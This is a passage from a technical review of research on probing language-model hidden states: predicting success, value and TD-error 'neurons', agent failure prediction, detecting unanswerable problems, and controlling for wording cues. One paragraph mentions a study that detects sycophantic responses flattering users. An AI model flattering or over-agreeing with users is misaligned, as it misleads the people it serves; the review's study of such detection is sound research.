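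Most of that saving was available without a probe. Using medium effort for every problem gave 91.4% accuracy for $11.78, while high effort gave 92.0% for $40.00. Choosing with probes gave 92.1% for $12.56, including the cost of reading each question. The probes helped more on AIME, where they matched the best option's 93.3% for about a third less money, while medium effort reached only 83.3%. However, that test has just 30 problems. On GSM8K, a small mathematics model was as accurate as any other, and always using it was slightly cheaper than choosing with probes.

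### From trivia to mathematics

The signal found by a success probe may not be specific to the model, even though the probe is trained on that model's own results. A predictor given only the questions could also learn which kinds the model tends to fail. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared the two by training both on trivia questions and testing them on other subjects.

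The experiments used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe was the average hidden state at the question's last token for questions the model answered correctly, minus the same average for questions it got wrong. The comparison predictor used a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The ranges cover the AUROC for all six models.

| Test questions | Model's hidden states | Question text |
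|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| A person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the question text predicted success better than the hidden states did for five of the six models. On new factual subjects and simple sums, the hidden states did better, usually by a wide margin. This suggests that they contained information about the model's knowledge that the questions alone did not reveal.

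The failure on GSM8K matters more for plans, because a word problem, like a plan, takes several dependent steps, and a model capable of each step can still make a mistake. Answering a trivia question only requires having stored the right fact, which may already be detectable once the model has processed the question. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did better, so there was some signal to find. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes also transferred from MATH to GSM8K, with an AUROC of around 0.7 in most cases. Success in mathematics therefore seems to be represented along a different direction in the hidden states from success in trivia, and a probe trained on trivia may be no use for judging plans.

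Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pushed them to answer. The questions that drew this reply scored lower on the probe than questions the model answered incorrectly. The probe may therefore detect something that also leads the model to decline, but the researchers did not test this by changing the hidden states.

### Following the estimate through a solution

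Once a model has begun writing, its chance of success changes with what it has written. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, the expected final reward from a situation is called its value. If a correct result earns 1 and anything else 0, the value of a partly written solution sₜ is

V(sₜ) = probability that this model, continuing from sₜ, finishes correctly

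The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the change in value after a step:

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

The factor γ discounts later rewards and is close to 1 here. A positive error means the step made success more likely, and a negative one means it made success less likely.

Suppose a model starts the three-block puzzle with a 0.6 chance of solving it within four actions. With γ = 1, its first three steps could give the following values.

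| Step | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Put down A | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Pick up C | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

"Pick up C" is legal, but afterwards only one action remains, and reaching the goal takes three more. A probe for step validity should accept this action, while a probe for the TD error should flag it.

Value also depends on how often the model chooses each move. If this model starts with "unstack A from B" three times out of four and otherwise with the illegal "pick up B", its value at the start is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. A model that always started with "unstack A from B" and then did equally well would have a value of 0.8 for the same puzzle.

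### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained two-layer probes to predict value from hidden states. The training pushed each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual result. They then removed inputs from the probes, smallest weights first, and found that the probes predicted success about as well from less than 1% of a layer's hidden-state numbers. They call these numbers value neurons, after brain cells that respond to expected reward.

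Predictions made before the first token were only modestly accurate. Across four models and two collections of questions, the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. The 0.67 is somewhat inflated because it uses the degree of pruning that worked best. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both collections. When the probes read the last token of a finished answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

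The researchers then set the value neurons in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and tested it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The model's normal accuracy was 75.2%. Each row below shows its accuracy with a different 1% of the layer set to zero.

| Zeroed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
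| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The controls in layer 2 also included zeroing numbers known for unusually large activations, which left accuracy at 76.0%. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few numbers that dominate comparisons between hidden states, lowered it to 65.8%. Zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy more than any of the controls did.

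The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but this doesn't show that it relies on an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They caution that value neurons may overlap with neurons that have large activations, and that probes trained on other attempts may select different ones. The fall to 1.2% in layer 5 also looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one kind of information.

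Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 hardly changed recall of facts, which the researchers present as evidence that the effect is specific. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But this test could miss general damage, because factual answers are short and errors accumulate over a long solution. If an edit caused a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens, 99% of five-token answers would avoid one, but only 45% of 400-token solutions would. A more direct test would raise or lower the model's estimate of its chance of success without damaging the model, then check whether it became more likely to continue or abandon its approach.

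Their second set, the dopamine neurons, is named after brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. To measure temporal-difference (TD) errors, the researchers had the model complete its solution many times from the end of each paragraph and recorded how often it succeeded. They trained and tested probes only on paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3. Even then, the average rank correlation across layers was only 0.28.

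Such a weak signal can still improve accuracy. A program had the model write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one that the best layer's probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random and 67.3% when it used the model's own judgement of whether each version was correct. Because the program chose between the versions, the gain doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it writes on its own.

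### Training a model with its own estimates

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use estimates of success in training. Reinforcement learning works better if it compares each result with what was expected. If a model usually fails a problem, a correct attempt should count for more than one on a problem it nearly always solves:

advantage = reward − expected reward

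If the expected reward is 0.3, subtracting it from the actual reward makes a success count as +0.7 and a failure as −0.3. Existing methods estimate the expected reward by averaging many attempts or by training a second model of about the same size. Choi and colleagues estimate it using a linear probe on the model's own hidden states, together with measures of how uncertain the model was about each token.

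The probe's input also includes hidden states from the reasoning, which can indicate whether an attempt succeeded. If the probe predicted 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, the advantage would always be zero and the model would learn nothing. The researchers therefore have the model make two attempts at each problem and calculate the expected reward for each attempt from the hidden states of the other.

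With equal computing budgets, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 on 17 benchmarks using this method, compared with 56.8 using a leading method that makes eight attempts per problem. Replacing the probe's prediction with the other attempt's actual result lowered the average to 56.4. The probe also stayed accurate as training changed the model. The estimates are therefore good enough for a training algorithm to use, although here too the algorithm uses them, not the model.

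### Predicting failure in agent runs

An agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, so a run can go wrong long before it ends. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a run would fail. They used three small models in two environments: TextCraft, where the agent combines materials to make an item, and WebShop, where it has to buy a product that fits a request.

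In TextCraft, the probes for the two Qwen models reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first action. In WebShop, the AUROC of the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. Stopping runs with a high predicted risk of failure reduced the number of generated tokens by 25% to 60%, with settings meant to let 90% of successful runs finish. A monitor based on behaviour, including token probabilities and error messages, did barely better than chance in the first round.

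In this comparison, the behavioural monitor did not receive the task description, but the agent's hidden states could reflect it. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks left out of its training data, so it could not rely on memorising which tasks fail, but it could still learn that recipes with many ingredients usually fail.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can have a high AUROC without distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information about individual attempts could assign a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over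 all 20 attempts but 0.5 within either task.

They separate the two kinds of comparison with the formula

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(across)

where w is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task and model. In the example, w is 18 out of 100. In large collections it is tiny, at less than 0.07% in all of theirs. For Ruan and colleagues' TextCraft runs, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, it can't exceed 1% in the first round, so their scores say very little about telling a good run from a bad one on the same task.

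In one collection of about 80,000 runs, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Predictors based on the runs themselves did much worse within tasks:

| Turns observed | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

These predictors used observable features such as message lengths and errors. The researchers also trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models that had attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times. Early in a run, these probes were also weak at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, and the early monitors as a group scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early would have been worthwhile only at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 or higher. Prediction improved later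 in the run and was better for weaker agents, so signs of failure may have been clearer in Ruan and colleagues' small models than they would be in larger ones.

The recordings of those 500 tasks come from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which reports more encouraging results about the code itself. Its probes predicted whether an agent's current program compiled and whether it passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for full correctness. They also predicted the results of future edits better than chance up to 25 steps ahead. Task difficulty could explain part of this, since edits on difficult tasks are more likely to fail at any step.

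An agent's confidence seems similarly uninformative until late in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points above the average for the first 70% of the run when the run ended correctly, and 6 points below it when the run ended incorrectly. Earlier confidence was of limited use for predicting which runs would fail.

### What a low estimate says about a plan

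Suppose a probe estimates that a model has a 5% chance of solving a Blocksworld puzzle. The model may have started a bad plan, the puzzle may be too hard for it, or the goal may be impossible. An estimate made before the first token can't be based on a written plan, because none exists yet. If the estimate starts high and drops after a particular action, that action is the more likely cause. Further attempts can help distinguish between these explanations.

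| Further attempt | Bad plan | Puzzle too hard for the model | Impossible goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model starts again | Often succeeds | Usually fails | Always fails |
| Planning software searches fully | Finds a plan | Finds a plan | Shows that no plan exists |

A probe experiment would need similar comparisons. To test whether hidden states reflect a plan's quality, researchers could keep the model and puzzle fixed and compare good and bad plans of the same length. They could also compare steps within one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) does this by training probes to identify the step at which a finished run failed. Task difficulty is the same for every step, so it can't help the probe choose between them.

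A high estimate is also ambiguous. Value includes the chance that the model will notice a mistake and correct it, so it can stay high while the plan it has written is infeasible. For example, a reasoning model might write "pick up B", realise that A is in the way and start again. Its chance of success could be close to 1 throughout, even though its first plan could never have worked.

A probe trained only on the model's successes and failures also isn't trained to distinguish an impossible puzzle from one that is merely too hard for the model. If the model never finds a plan for either, both get the same label.

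## Do models represent that a task is impossible, and why?

Several groups have trained probes to predict whether a problem has an answer, in order to separate impossible tasks from those a model merely fails. They used mathematics, code and questions about a text rather than plans, because answerable problems of these kinds are easy to make unanswerable.

### Making a problem unanswerable

The simplest way to make a problem unsolvable is to delete a fact it needs. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a problem about a payphone that charges $0.25 a minute for the first 16 minutes and $0.20 a minute after that. A 36-minute call costs 16 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.20 = $8. If the sentence that gives the starting price r is deleted, the cost becomes 16r + 4. The remaining text shows only that the price drops to $0.20, so the call could cost any amount above $7.20.

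Researchers can also add a contradiction to a problem. In ReliableMath, a collection of altered mathematics problems, one task is to count the number plates whose two letters are different but also the same. SUM, another such collection, includes problems with an unrealistic condition, unrelated objects or no question. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) instead uses tasks that break a formal rule, such as 84 ÷ 0 or a Python expression that adds a number to a word.

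The number of answers consistent with everything the problem states shows how these cases differ:

- One answer: the problem is answerable.
- Several answers: a fact is missing.
- No answer: the problem contains a contradiction or breaks a rule.

Papers often use "unsolvable" both for problems that are missing a fact and for problems that no plan can solve. "Unanswerable" fits both better, because a problem with a missing fact may have a solution that nobody can identify from the text. In the three-block puzzle, if the text doesn't say where A is, nobody can tell whether "pick up B" is allowed. If the goal is A on B and B on A, no plan exists, no matter where A starts.

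Deleting a sentence from a problem doesn't always make it unanswerable. One problem labeled "unanswerable" in Li and Gu's training data asks for the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. The angles must add up to 180 degrees, so the answer is 90 degrees. Some probes have probably learned from mislabeled problems like this one.

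### Questions about a text

This line of research began with Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They asked three open models questions about passages that sometimes didn't contain the answer. For each model and question set, they trained a linear probe on 800 examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the model's reply. The probes' F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions were all above 75 out of 100. Probes on the first layer, where the hidden states don't yet reflect the rest of the text, never scored above 49.

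The models usually answered unanswerable questions unless the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. This hint affected the F1 scores of even the smallest model, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters.

| Question set | Model's replies, no hint | Model's replies, with hint | Probe, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Natural Questions, search queries | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
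| MuSiQue, several linked facts | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

With the hint, Flan-T5's replies were about as accurate as the probe. The probe had found information that the model could report with the hint but left out of its replies without it. Even with the hint, the other two models did clearly worse than their probes on MuSiQue.

Slobodkin and colleagues also removed all linearly decodable information about answerability from one model's hidden state at the first token. The F1 of its replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model used the information. Its exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit did some general damage. Removing random directions, as in amnesic probing, would show how much of the effect was specific to answerability.

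### Long reasoning about unanswerable problems

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems from SUM. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before answering. In the prompt, the researchers told the models not to make assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

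R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable problems. It made up an answer to 27.8% and was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on the other 55.3%. The best model, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 54.2%.

The researchers trained linear probes on the models' attention updates, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from the SUM dataset. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the reasoning tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 0.8 in most models. The same probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on a second dataset, UMWP, so they hadn't just learned the peculiarities of SUM.

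Liu and colleagues then used the probe as a monitor. At the end of each segment of reasoning, often marked by a word such as "wait", a program checked the probe's predicted probability that the problem was unanswerable. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the program inserted a warning that information might be missing, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on something unstated. It also cut the reasoning short. The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B show what each part contributed.

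| Intervention | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 62.0% |
| Probe, warning and early stop | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Probe and warning only | 43.3% | 61.9% |
| Probe and early stop only | 26.1% | 62.3% |
| Model's own interim answer instead of the probe | 53.1% | 58.1% |

For the last row, the program asked the model for an answer at each pause and intervened if the model replied "I don't know". This worked nearly as well as the probe in this model but much less well in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the abstention rate was 41.6%, compared with 73.9% for the probe. The method is useful, but because it changes the text the model reads rather than its hidden states, it doesn't show that the model uses the signal the probe detects. A comparison in which every problem triggered the warning would show how much the probe's timing matters.

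### Doubts the model has already written down

A probe applied to the whole train of thought may detect something stated openly in the text. In one transcript from Liu and colleagues, for example, the model writes that the problem may not give enough information. If the probe were picking up such remarks, we would expect its accuracy to rise during the reasoning, as it does, because the remarks accumulate.

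Li and Gu had a language model read Qwen3-4B's reasoning, but not its final answers, on 404 unanswerable problems. In 316 cases (78%), the reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise or a similar flaw. Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer in 135 of those 316 cases (42.7%). This report gap can be found without a probe, because the reasoning includes the flaw that the answer leaves out.

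Li and Gu's own probes had an average AUROC of 0.957 across layers, but they used the hidden state just before the end of the reasoning, so the same objection applies. Li and Gu then trained the model for ten updates on the payphone problem alone, teaching it to imitate a copy of itself that had been told to abstain when necessary. Afterwards it answered in only 16 of the 356 cases where its reasoning identified a flaw. The original probes still scored 0.955 on the retrained model. Li and Gu conclude that training changed how the model responds to missing premises but not how well it detects them. The results fit that conclusion, but the retrained model also kept writing down the flaws, which could explain why the probes still worked.

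Liu and colleagues tried to test for awareness by interrupting the model's reasoning and asking it why the problem was unanswerable. The model often explained correctly, even when it later failed to abstain. This is weak evidence that it had already noticed the flaw, because the question reveals that there is one.

### Before the first token of the answer

Probing before the model has written anything avoids this objection. Du and Hu paired answerable prompts with impossible ones of the same type and similar length, and took the hidden state at each prompt's last token. They removed the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable prompts vary most, then subtracted the average for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones. The resulting direction separated impossible prompts from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion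 parameters.

That average hides large differences between types of impossibility. The ranges below cover eight models.

| Impossible request | What reveals the problem | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 84 ÷ 0 | The zero | 0.97–1.00 |
| Real square root of −9 | The minus sign | 1.00 |
| Ways to choose 10 items from 3 | Comparing two numbers | 0.76–1.00 |
| Eleventh item of a three-item Python list | Comparing position and length | 0.58–0.98 |
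| tan(π/2) | Where the function is undefined | 0.67–0.87 |
| Inverse of the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | Calculating 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0 | 0.55–0.96 |

The scores are nearly perfect when one visible feature gives the problem away, but when the model has to calculate something, they vary by model and can fall almost to chance. Impossible plans are more like the matrix case, because nothing in "A on B and B on A" is as conspicuous as a division by zero. Either half is an ordinary goal. The 0.939 therefore probably overstates how well such a probe would do on plans.

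Du and Hu also steered four of the models. Adding the direction while Mistral-7B responded to possible requests made it treat more of them as invalid. The increase was larger than with a random direction, by 33 percentage points for mathematics and 35 for code. Subtracting the direction on impossible requests made the model answer more of them, by 38 points for mathematics and 44 for code. The other three models gave mixed results, partly because stronger steering made them produce nonsense. Adding the direction had a smaller effect, 4 to 24 points, on questions about a passage that contained the answer.

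If this direction influences behaviour, it is puzzling that models answer impossible requests so often. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest an explanation based on the model's own preference for its first token. They compared the best-scoring token that could begin an answer with the best-scoring one that could begin a reply such as "I don't know":

margin = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

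Across ten models and three sets of questions, the margin, which is positive when the model favours answering, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. But it was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced the margin to particular attention heads and MLPs. Components in earlier layers raised it, and components in later layers lowered it, but often not by enough to make it negative. A model can therefore contain a usable signal that a question is unanswerable and still be more likely to answer it.

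### Separate probes for the problem and the verdict

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe, K, predicts whether the problem is unsolvable. The verbalization probe, V, predicts whether the model's response treats it as unsolvable, which another language model judges. The problems came from ReliableMath, which has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants. They sampled 20 tokens from each response, so the probes also use hidden states from text the model has already written.

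The cosine between the two probes' weights is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It ranged from 0.255 to 0.647, which corresponds to angles from about 75° down to 50°.

| Model | Angle between K and V | AUROC of K (problem unsolvable) | AUROC of V (model treats it as unsolvable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75° | 0.655 | 0.844 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70° | 0.728 | 0.902 |
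| Gemma 4 31B | 68° | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62° | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60° | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 52° | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 50° | 0.824 | 0.850 |

The researchers conclude that models represent the two properties separately. But K and V overlap considerably compared with two random directions, which would be almost exactly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two probes for the same property wouldn't point in exactly the same direction if they were trained on different samples, so the angle between them would be the right comparison for deciding how separate K and V are.

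In the number-plate problem, Llama-3.1-8B calculated that 1,170 plates have two different letters that are the same. K classified the problem as unsolvable, but the model treated it as solvable, as V had predicted.

Xiros and colleagues then varied the prompt. One version allowed the model to reply that a problem was unsolvable, and a stronger one added that this was highly likely. With the stronger version, only V's prediction changed in 27% to 55% of unsolvable cases, depending on the model, and only K's changed in 8% to 13%. The researchers infer that prompts affect a model's answer about solvability more than its internal representation of it.

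Some of this difference comes from the training procedure. The researchers pooled responses to all the prompts, and a problem keeps its K label whichever prompt comes with it, so training pushes K to stay the same across prompts. The V label changes whenever a prompt leads the model to a different verdict, so V has to follow those changes.

Pooling also creates a possible shortcut. A fourth prompt told the model that the problem was probably unsolvable because of a contradiction or missing information, and the researchers used it only for unsolvable problems. If the pool includes this prompt for a quarter of the unsolvable cases, a probe that detected only its effects and otherwise guessed would have an AUROC of

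0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

That is close to Llama-3.1-8B's 0.655 but well below the Qwen models' scores. Reporting K's score separately for each prompt would settle the question.

One result weakens the objection about written doubts. In the reasoning models, K was above chance from the start of the reasoning and stayed fairly level, while V started lower, rose steadily and overtook K. Unlike the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probes, K's score therefore didn't depend on doubts accumulating in the text.

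Steering had a detectable effect on abstention only in the Qwen models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, adding V, or K and V together, at every token increased abstention on unsolvable problems, but at high strengths the model also abstained on about 60% to 80% of solvable ones, up from 1%. Xiros and colleagues avoided most of these mistaken abstentions by steering only at tokens where K predicted that the problem was unsolvable. With this restriction, K and V together worked best in the 4-billion-parameter model, and K alone worked best in the 30-billion-parameter one. In Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1, steering shifted the probes' readings without detectably changing abstention, so these results don't show that either model uses the information the probes decode.

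### From the correct label to knowledge

The experiment does not establish that K is a knowledge probe. K predicts a label that the researchers supplied, using anything in the hidden states that correlates with it. It may be detecting the model's recognition that two conditions conflict, or a trace of an awkwardly inserted sentence. Probes can succeed by using such surface features. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format entirely explained the result.

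A probe's score is also hard to interpret if variants of the same problem are split between the training and test sets. ReliableMath has on average 3.5 unsolvable variants of each original problem, so a probe could be trained on near-copies of its test problems. This doesn't always raise the score, because the solvable original is also a near-copy and has the opposite label.

| Study | Hidden states from | Versions of one problem kept together | AUROC |
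|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, SUM | All of the reasoning | Yes, in pairs | 0.88–0.94 |
| Li and Gu | End of the reasoning | Yes | 0.96 |
| Du and Hu | End of the prompt | Not stated | 0.84–0.99 |
| Xiros and colleagues | Tokens spread over the response | Not stated | 0.66–0.87 |

Xiros and colleagues say that they tested on held-out problems, but they don't say whether they counted all variants of one original as the same problem. Li and Gu are the most explicit about this, and they kept each family of problems entirely in either the training set or the test set. Their result held when they tested only on pairs of a solvable problem and its unanswerable twin. However, their test set has just 84 problems, and the unanswerable twin, which is missing a sentence, is usually shorter.

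A stronger test is whether a probe works on a kind of impossibility it wasn't trained on. Du and Hu built a direction from cases of broken formal rules, then applied it to other kinds of faulty requests. Depending on the model, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 on word problems that lacked necessary information and from 0.59 to 0.90 on questions with a false premise. Some models therefore seem to have a fairly general signal that a request has no proper answer, while in others the signal seems largely tied to one kind of fault.

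### Whether hidden states contain the reason

A general signal of this kind could help a model abstain but not repair a plan, because different faults need different responses, as variations on the three-block puzzle show.

| What the model is given | Fault | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| A description that doesn't say where A is | Missing fact | Ask where A is |
| A description in which A is on B and B is clear | Contradiction | Point out the conflict |
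| A plan that begins "pick up B" | Broken precondition | Move A first |
| A limit of three actions | Resource shortfall | Ask for a fourth action |
| The goal "A on B and B on A" | Unreachable goal | Reject the goal |

Models can often explain why a task is impossible. With the intervention, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 60.9% of Liu and colleagues' unanswerable problems and gave the right reason for 53.2%, so most of its abstentions came with a correct explanation. The model must therefore have information about the reason by the time it writes the explanation. This doesn't show that it has the information earlier, or when it makes up an answer.

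How models behave also depends on what is wrong with the problem. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tested models on 274 problems with six kinds of missing or conflicting premises, and no model did well on all six. This could mean that models lack a single detector of impossibility that works equally well on all six kinds, or the differences could arise after detection, when the model selects a response.

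No one appears to have trained a probe to tell a missing fact from a contradiction. Xiros and colleagues have the labels to do this, because they know which method produced each unsolvable variant, but they trained K on both kinds together. Du and Hu's 24 categories include operations with an unmet requirement, such as division by zero, which somewhat resemble a broken precondition, and Python programs that would run forever, which somewhat resemble a resource shortfall. Their direction separates both from answerable requests, but it gives each prompt only one score for how impossible the request looks. They didn't test whether other directions identify the category.

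Two lines of work come closer to answering this question. The Othello probes described earlier sorted illegal moves into three kinds of rule violation, which shows that a small network can represent why a step is forbidden. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tests whether probes can distinguish problems a model never solves, problems it solves on another attempt, and attempts that were recoverable until a particular step. These categories describe how often or when a model fails rather than what is wrong with the task. A model might never solve a problem because a fact is missing or because the problem is too hard.

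Researchers could create many puzzles with each of the five faults in the three-block puzzle, train a probe to identify the fault from the model's hidden states, and test the probe in another domain such as Logistics, where the missing fact might be a package's location and the scarce resource might be fuel. The wording would have to vary so that no phrase identifies the fault. For example, a limit of three actions should also appear in puzzles that need only two. If the probe confused the faults with one another in the new domain but still separated faulty puzzles from sound ones, the hidden states would contain a general signal that the puzzle is faulty, but not a decodable reason for it.

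## Is the signal more than fluent wording and familiar problems?

Wording can reveal whether a plan works, just as it can reveal that a puzzle is faulty. If the working plans in a dataset are better phrased, more typical or about easier topics than the failing ones, a probe could score well without detecting anything about feasibility.

### When a fluency detector passes the test

Suppose half the plans in a collection work, and 90% of the working plans are fluent but only 10% of the failing ones are. This could easily happen if researchers made the failing plans by corrupting working ones. A probe that labels every fluent plan "works" and every clumsy plan "fails" will be right 90% of the time. The probe's accuracy falls to 50% if fluency is equally common in both groups, and to 10% if the two percentages are swapped.

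| Working plans that are fluent | Failing plans that are fluent | Probe that detects only fluency | Probe that judges feasibility correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 80% |

On test data that resembles the training data, the fluency detector looks like the better probe. But the less fluent plan can realistically be the correct one, since a fluent plan can be impossible and a correct plan written in nonsense words looks clumsy.

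A low score in the last row would show what the probe relied on, but not everything the hidden states contain. Training favours whatever separates the examples most easily, so a probe may rely on fluency even if the hidden states also contain information about feasibility. Researchers would have to train a new probe on balanced data to find out whether they do.

### Matched pairs and word counts

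The most direct control is to compare working and failing plans matched for length, topic and style. In the best pairs, the plan is identical and only the starting arrangement differs. For example, "Pick up B, stack B on C" works if A is beside B but fails if A is on B, so the plan's wording can't distinguish the two cases. But matching removes only the differences that researchers have thought of.

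A text baseline shows how much the remaining differences matter. The usual choice, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text, gives rare words more weight and passes the weighted counts to a simple classifier. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this classifier and a predictor that always chooses the most common label. A probe gets an unfair advantage over the baseline if researchers try it on every layer and report the best test score, so *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer using only training data.

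A classifier that uses only word counts can perform almost as well as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect responses that flatter the user or agree with them too readily. For Gemma-3-12B, a word classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. Lugoloobi and colleagues' success probes outperformed predictions based on the problem's wording by a clearer margin.

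The baseline also needs the same text as the model. In *Why2Speak*, probes that predicted whether a model would intervene or abstain barely beat a word classifier before the model had reasoned, but clearly beat it afterwards. The classifier used only the prompt, while the later hidden states also reflected the model's written reasoning. Part of the gain could therefore come from the words in that reasoning, which the classifier didn't have.

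Comparisons with text baselines can also prove only so much, because a model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain more information about a plan's feasibility than the text does. Planning software given the same puzzle would beat every probe. A probe that does no better than a word count may be detecting surface cues, but a tie with a powerful language model is weaker evidence of this, because that model may have worked out the answer too.

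### A stronger reader of the same text

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with both kinds of reader. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. For each logic question, it read a few facts and rules and judged whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test covered only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

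| Predictor of a correct final answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the model's own tokens | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word classifier on the prompt and the same 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

The probe clearly beat the word classifier, so it was detecting more than telltale words. It did not beat DeBERTa, a language model built for classifying text, but DeBERTa's result was sensitive to the grading method. Some responses gave more than one final answer. When Kirin graded the first instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while a probe reached 0.777 under the same grading.

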